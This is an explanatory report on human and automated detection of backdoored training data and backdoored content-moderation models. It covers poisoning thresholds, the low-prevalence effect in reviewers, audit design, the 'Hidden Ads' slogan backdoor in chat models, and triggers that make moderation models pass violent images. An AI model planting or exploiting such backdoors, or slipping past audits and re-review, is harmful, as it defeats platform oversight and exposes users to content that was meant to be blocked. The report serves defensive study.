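Reviewers may not need to find every poisoned sample to stop an attack. In the *SilentCall* runs, a backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned examples. If reviewers removed 61 per cent of 1,000 poisoned examples, about 390 would remain, too few for the backdoor to form. With a false-alarm rate of 17.4 per cent, they would also discard about 550 of 3,181 clean examples. These error rates come from pictures of traffic signs and may not apply to agent training data, and an attacker who expected a review could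 plant more examples. Partial removal also fails when it leaves enough poisoned samples for the attack to work, as *SteganoBackdoor* showed with filtered film-review sentences.

### People miss more when targets are rare

The arithmetic so far assumes that a reviewer keeps the error rates she had in a test where half the images were poisoned. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people become much less accurate when targets are rare, which suggests that she would miss a larger share of poisoned images when few are present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper, reports that misses in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when the share of displays with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

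Experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), experienced readers of breast X-rays missed 30 per cent of cancers when the cases were mixed into their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. These figures come from a trade-press summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

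People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they become more cautious about reporting them. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large average shift in the response criterion, c, meaning that people needed more evidence before they reported a target. They found no reliable change in sensitivity, d′. Rarity therefore tends to lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

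In Nguyen and Tran's test, the response criterion (c) for the warp was 0.32. If c rose to 0.82 in a real audit and sensitivity (d′) stayed the same, the hit rate would fall from 61 to 42 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 17 to 8 per cent. If one image in 100 were poisoned, precision would rise slightly, from 3.4 to 5.3 per cent. The reviewer would spend less time on clean images but miss more than half of the poisoned ones.

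Tests in which 20 to 50 per cent of the items are poisoned may therefore overstate reviewers' hit rates. Nguyen and Tran, Xiang and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues each tested at a single prevalence, so their results can't show how large the effect is for triggers. *SteganoBackdoor* used one poisoned sentence in 100 but had no comparison group with a higher proportion. A direct test would show two groups of people the same poisoned images but mix in far more clean images for one group.

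The effect could be smaller in a data audit than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they were right, and data auditors rarely get such feedback. They also found signs of publication bias, with more extreme effects in smaller studies.

However, most of their low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, far more than a poisoned web collection would contain. Rarer targets may be much harder to find. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports on people playing a game in which they searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Detection fell steadily as the logarithm of an item's frequency fell. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time in 92 per cent of cases, but those that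 appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time in only 27 per cent. An auditor who looks for patches, warps, filters and odd captions at the same time has a similar problem, because each kind of trigger is rarer than poisoned data as a whole.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are hasty responses. Their participants often knew they had just passed over a target, and caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, mainly blame drifting attention, based on a study of 60 people. An audit tool can deal with hasty responses fairly easily by letting reviewers go back, while drifting attention is a reason to keep sessions short.

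Few other remedies have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a method that would suit an audit. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a known target and gave feedback on them, participants found more of the targets in the other displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags.

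An audit team could measure its reviewers' hit rate on the actual data by mixing known poisoned samples into the review queue. If the reviewers caught 31 of 50 planted samples, their true rate for that kind of trigger would probably be between 47 and 75 per cent. The team would need to keep a list of the planted samples and remove them all before training.

But in a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays showed the same kind of target, so practice on patch triggers may do little to help people detect warping triggers. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that screening with known cases inserted was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

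### An audit that uses inspection where it is strong

A workable audit would start by ranking items automatically, because increasing the share of poisoned items in the queue raises precision more than any likely improvement in reviewers' ability to spot triggers. For example, with Huang and colleagues' isolation score set at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of patched images, about 3.7 per cent of flagged images would be poisoned, compared with 0.01 per cent of their whole collection of 2.3 million.

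A person with the error rates from Nguyen and Tran's patch test could review the roughly 6,000 flagged images in five or six hours. She would flag about 200 poisoned and 350 clean images, a precision of 36 per cent. If she reviewed the whole collection instead, she would flag about 140,000 clean images. This example assumes that clean images with high isolation scores look no stranger to a person than other clean images. They may well look stranger, which would increase false alarms.

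A team that trains a classifier can rank its data by training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each sample. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that models usually learn poisoned samples more easily than clean ones, so most samples with a very low loss are poisoned. Because some clean samples have an equally low loss, a fixed cut-off can't separate the two groups. This overlap matters less in an audit, where reviewers only need a queue with a high share of poisoned samples.

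Reviewers who see only the top of a ranking will miss any poisoned items ranked lower. According to NIST, methods that filter training data work best when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large fraction of it, and are less effective against stealthy attacks. In one study it cites, two such methods failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. It also cites a theoretical result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data. A team should therefore also review some lower-ranked items, and shouldn't treat an unremarkable score as proof that an item is clean.

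### Reviewing clusters

Reviewers can find triggers more easily by looking at groups of similar items than at single ones. NIST describes activation clustering, which groups training samples by a model's internal representation of them, so that backdoored samples may form their own group. A person who sees 20 pictures from such a group together can notice a mark that recurs in the same corner, or a shirt that everyone is wearing. GPT-4o also found hidden logos more easily when it saw several pictures together.

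Grouping helps even if the reviewer judges each picture separately, because the errors that make single flags nearly worthless largely cancel out over 20 pictures. Suppose she looks at 20 pictures from each group, with the hit and false-alarm rates for the warp, and rejects any group in which she flags at least half. If her judgements are independent, she rejects 90 per cent of the groups made up entirely of warped pictures and fewer than one in 1,000 of the clean groups.

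In practice, her judgements would not be independent. A group of old scanned photographs may all look warped, and she might reject the whole group. A cluster may be only partly poisoned. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the clean-label attack was much harder to isolate than the others, so its poisoned examples might not form a cluster at all.

A team could also ask people which picture in a group looks most suspicious, without asking whether any of them is poisoned. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which this kind of question eliminated the effect of rarity, because people no longer had to decide whether a target was present. However, people will also pick a suspect from every clean group. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had chosen was a target. A team could give the second step to someone else,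 or replace it with an automatic check of whether the same mark appears elsewhere in the data.

### Inputs together with their answers

Some poisoned samples, like the relabelled stop sign, look odd only when the reviewer sees the input and output together. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned examples paired a harmful request and a trigger with a harmful answer, while the other harmful requests received refusals. A reviewer who reads only the requests can see that some end in an unusual phrase, but has to read the answers to find that a dataset meant to teach refusal contains instructions for doing harm.

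*Hidden Ads* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for chat models that leaves nothing odd in the input. A user uploads an ordinary picture, such as one of food, and asks for a recommendation. The model answers correctly and then adds an advertising slogan chosen by the attacker. The picture and the question are both what the model's owner expects, so even a perfect reviewer of inputs would pass them. Yao and colleagues argue that this makes the attack harder to detect, and that blocking the trigger would mean blocking normal use.

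Inspecting the answers can reveal the attack because they repeat a slogan. One recommendation with a slogan could pass for clumsy marketing, but the same slogan after hundreds of recommendations is hard to explain innocently. If samples like these were in a training set, searching the answers for repeated sentences would quickly find them, as it would the banana captions used against CLIP. A reviewer could then compare the answers.

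Auditors may be unable to inspect the training data. In the scenarios that Yao and colleagues consider, the attacker either tunes the model and distributes it, or writes the hidden instructions for a company's chatbot. The people who deploy the model never receive the poisoned examples, so they have to test its answers.

### Records of origin

Provenance records let auditors use what they know about an item's source instead of its appearance. Suppose that all 100 poisoned images in a collection of 10,000 came from a contributor who supplied 500 images. An auditor who confirms one poisoned image and looks up its source can then inspect only that contributor's images, of which 20 per cent are poisoned, compared with 1 per cent of the whole collection. With the error rates for the warp, precision rises from 3.4 to 47 per cent. The team might instead discard all 500 without looking at them. A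 related technique, which NIST calls "poison forensics", starts from an attack noticed in a finished model and traces it back to the training samples responsible.

Records can also show that data has changed since someone checked it. Collections such as LAION-400M list web addresses, and the picture at an address may change after the curators have seen it. If the curators recorded a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, an altered file's hash will no longer match the recorded one. But a hash can't show that the file was clean when the curators recorded it, and it also fails to match when a website only resizes the picture.

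### What official guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, focuses mainly on such records. It recommends recording where data came from in a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite, checking files against hashes, and having everyone who revises a dataset sign the new version. These measures don't require anyone to see a trigger, and they would help an auditor trace one once it was discovered.

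The guidance also asks organisations to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before they take it in, and not to store suspicious data. At a single human reviewer's error rates for the warp, discarding every flagged image would remove about one clean image in six and leave more than a third of the warped ones. Discarding makes more sense for items that a ranking, a reviewer and the source records all give reason to suspect.

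NSA suggests requiring a formal certificate that data and models from outside suppliers are free from known compromised data. The word "known" limits the assurance this provides, because a supplier who has never looked for backdoors could honestly sign the certificate.

NIST's taxonomy describes defences but does not require anyone to use them. For backdoors, it covers filtering the training data, reconstructing the trigger from a finished model, inspecting and repairing the model, and training methods with a mathematical guarantee against a limited amount of poison. It does not list human review of samples. NIST notes that most of these defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, and that newer triggers based on meaning would challenge several of them.

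The EU AI Act goes further because it is law. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require those systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. It lets the provider choose the method and sets no minimum hit rate or sample size. A provider who relied on people inspecting a random sample would have to explain why that was appropriate, which would be difficult for a web-scale collection because of how large the sample would need to be.

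## What does trigger detection mean for content moderation?

A moderator can undo a trigger's effect without finding the trigger. If a backdoored moderation model passes a violent picture as safe, anyone who looks at the picture can see the violence, even if the trigger is invisible. But a person may never see the picture, because platforms leave most decisions to software and some of their checks cover only content the software removed.

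### Moderation models as targets

A moderation model receives an upload, sometimes with the platform's written rules, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "graphic violence". If the model has a backdoor, someone who knows the trigger can add it to a picture that the platform would normally block. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when a faint trigger was added, three backdoored moderation models passed 93 to 100 per cent of the images they would otherwise have flagged, while their performance on clean images hardly changed.

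The risk is greatest where software decides alone. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, an outside company's software assigns the labels for sexual content, nudity, graphic pictures and self-harm, while people assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. An image trigger could therefore affect the labels for the most visibly harmful pictures.

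Larger platforms automate even more. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content without prior human review, according to the company's own figures, reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's human moderation staff has shrunk by 26 per cent since September 2023.

### Seeing the violation instead of the trigger

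An attacker who posts a harmful picture usually wants people to see what it shows, so the trigger must leave the content recognisable to the audience and therefore to a moderator. This makes moderation easier than auditing training data, where a reviewer might see a correctly labelled picture of a frog whose only visible fault is that it is warped.

For a triggered image that the model has passed, the chance that human re-review exposes the mistake is

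$$P_{\text{exposed}} = r \times v$$

Here r is the chance that the image reaches a person, and v is the chance that the person recognises the violation. The formula does not include the trigger's visibility. Suppose that people re-review one passed image in 1,000 and recognise 90 per cent of violations. A single triggered image would almost certainly escape, but if an attacker posted 1,000 of them, people would have a 59 per cent chance of catching at least one.

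A moderator who finds a harmful post that a backdoored model missed will probably treat it as an ordinary mistake, because moderation models miss plenty of harmful posts without any trigger. The platform would have more reason to suspect a backdoor if the model kept passing blatant violations of a kind it normally catches, especially from the same few accounts. It could also give the missed images to an unrelated model, much as the PRISM system does with a suspect classifier. If the second model flags them easily, the problem is probably the first model and not the difficulty of the images.

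None of the moderation studies or platform reports cited here tested moderators on content with triggers. That moderators would still recognise the violation is an inference, though a strong one when the trigger is faint and the photograph is plainly violent. A test could show moderators the same harmful images with and without triggers, mixed into a realistic stream of safe ones. Moderators might miss more of the harmful images simply because they are rare, as people do in other visual searches.

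### Which decisions do platforms re-check?

Checking removals can't expose an image that a trigger caused the model to leave up. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such a check, in which people re-examine a sample of the content Meta has acted on. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram. These figures would stay the same if a backdoor let through a thousand violent pictures, though they matter to users whose posts were wrongly removed.

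Meta's prevalence measure is much closer to what is needed. Meta samples views of content, whether or not anyone has flagged it, and people label each post as violating or not. Two people may review the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 per cent of views, but it excludes private messages.

Sampling by views is more likely to find widely seen content than obscure content. On a platform with a billion views a day, a picture seen 1,000 times a day would appear in a daily sample of 100,000 views about one day in ten. Sampling this way is reasonable for measuring harm to the public, but less so for catching someone who shares triggered pictures with a small group.

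Pinterest samples views every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that the usual sampling weight of an item is

$$w = \text{views} \times (\text{risk score} + \epsilon)$$

The risk score comes from Pinterest's production safety models, and the small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection. Weighting by risk raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. The researchers correct for the weights, so their estimate of the violation rate stays accurate on average.

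This correction wouldn't help reviewers find a triggered image. If a backdoor lowered an image's risk score from 0.9 to 0.01, the image would be about 90 times less likely to enter the sample, ignoring the small constant. Sampling by views alone avoids this weakness, and Dobi and colleagues mention this method as an optional comparison when Pinterest updates its scoring model. For security, it would make sense to select part of every sample without using the risk score.

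After sampling, a large language model separate from the enforcement models labels the images, and people check a random subsample. Using a separate model helps because a trigger that works on one model won't necessarily work on another. But the labels are used only to measure prevalence, so before a post could be removed, someone would have to investigate the sampled violation and pass the finding to the enforcement team.

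Other uses of language models reduce the chance that a person sees a passed image. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta uses them to take items out of human review queues when it is sure there is no violation. This saves moderators time, but a backdoored model could remove a reported image from the queue before anyone looked at it. Meta also announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring tool had the same backdoor as the enforcement model, it would confirm the wrong decision.

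Published hit rates give little reassurance about content that passes moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported under EU law for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 96 per cent precision and 52 per cent recall, or hit rate, for its automated moderation. YouTube reported 0.15 per cent recall for user content, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted.

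TikTok reported a recall of 93.8 per cent, the same as the share of violating content its software handled without staff. It may have calculated recall only from violations it eventually acted on. If so, a harmful image that both the software and the staff missed would not lower the figure.

Users can also report an image that passed moderation to bring it to a person's attention. In the EU, they can take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that the centre overturned 70 per cent of the decisions to leave up reported hate speech that it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. These were disputed cases, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary decisions. Outside review can still reverse a platform's decision that a post is acceptable, although the centre's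 rulings are not binding (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026).

### How often do people and models disagree?

Re-review works only if the second reviewer judges the content correctly. Majumdar and colleagues compared the verdicts of four vision-language models with human verdicts on 4,000 Bluesky posts, including 1,000 drawn at random. Two of the researchers, who were not professional moderators, judged each post, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

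The table shows the results for the random posts. The counts are calculated from the reported precision and recall. These fit a total of 24 unsafe posts, but people judged 27 of the 1,000 posts unsafe, so a few posts may have dropped out of the comparison.

| Reviewer | Flagged by people and software | By people only | By software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 8 | 22 |
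| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 10 | 31 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 21 | 0 |

Gemini and people disagreed on only about 2 per cent of all the posts, because nearly all were safe, but they disagreed on 21 of the 37 posts that either flagged. An ordinary model therefore lets through enough harmful posts to hide a backdoor that someone uses only occasionally. The estimates are rough because there were so few unsafe posts, and Gemini's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 84 per cent.

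The same study suggests a better way to choose posts for re-review. Majumdar and colleagues searched for posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled but that closely resembled posts it had labelled. People judged 34.6 per cent of these unsafe, compared with 2.7 per cent of the random posts. A triggered picture of violence still resembles other pictures of violence, so such a search might find it. This would work only if the trigger did not affect the model that measures resemblance, which is more likely if that model shares no components with the moderation model.

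Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, compared language models with Pinterest's professional reviewers on adult content that specialists had already labelled. The models did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer, but neither matched the specialists. A second look by an ordinary moderator is therefore useful mainly because the trigger doesn't affect people, and less because the moderator applies the rules better.

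She may be a poor judge when the violation depends on context. In the Bluesky study, two models often disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable, and cited different parts of the policy. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test with 2,166 cases based on platforms' public rules, found that models could often identify some of the relevant evidence but failed to combine it into a justified decision. People find such cases hard too. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared AI models with 1,854 American adults who chose which of two posts was more likely to break a policy, and found that people and models responded similarly to how hard the choice was.

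Training also affects what reviewers count as a violation. Meta's measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent of views in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Trained reviewers who can miss a violation in a clean image can also miss it when the image contains a trigger.

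Models may detect some violations better than people do. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which new language models detected celebrity impersonation better than the company's existing automation and human review. Meta gives no error rates, but the result is plausible, since a moderator can't know every celebrity's face and real account. If a moderation model passes an image of this kind, a second, independent model might be a better check than a moderator working alone.

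### Why not flag every altered image?

A platform could instead look for the triggers themselves and send every picture that seems altered to a moderator. But users often add filters, stickers and captions, wear make-up, or repost images with logos on them, and repeated compression leaves blocky patches and blurred edges. All of these resemble known kinds of trigger, and most break no rule.

In the TrueBiometric test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 48 per cent of clean celebrity pictures as poisoned, and the five-model panel wrongly flagged 6 per cent. At the panel's rate, a platform that received a million clean face pictures a day would send about 56,000 of them to moderators, who would then have less time for posts that users had reported.

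Asking whether a post breaks the rules seems to cause fewer false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues included 1,000 posts from verified news media, universities, governments and similar organisations, and none of the models flagged any of them. The comparison with the face test is loose because the two tests used different models and pictures. A difference would still make sense, since a moderation policy defines violations but not suspicious alterations.

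The law also makes it awkward to remove a picture just because it looks altered. As Trujillo and colleagues explain, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit a statement of reasons when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms. A suspected trigger is neither illegal nor contrary to a platform's terms, unless those terms forbid such alterations. Signs of tampering are more useful as a reason to recheck an image that already seems harmful, or to investigate an account whose harmful images keep getting past moderation.

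### Do moderation decisions become training data?

A wrong decision could do further damage if the platform trains its next model on the current model's decisions. If the current model passed a violent picture containing a trigger, the picture would enter the training set as a poisoned sample labeled "safe". With enough of these samples, the new model could learn the same backdoor even though nobody had tampered with it directly. A moderator who corrected the label would remove this danger, and the corrected example might help the new model ignore the trigger.

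There is some evidence of such feedback, though it concerns expert decisions. At Pinterest, specialists examine widely viewed items that the measuring system repeatedly labels as violations. Dobi and colleagues write that confirmed false detections go into the reference set used for testing and help the team improve the model's instructions. New kinds of threat inform enforcement and monitoring. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company's experts design, train and evaluate its AI systems. Neither account shows that routine verdicts become training labels, so the self-reinforcing backdoor is possible but not documented.

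Expert-labelled reference sets like Pinterest's can show when a model or its instructions have become less accurate, but they won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the images carry the trigger. When moderators find a harmful image that the model passed, the platform should therefore keep the exact file for later tests, because a cleaned-up or resized copy may have lost the trigger.
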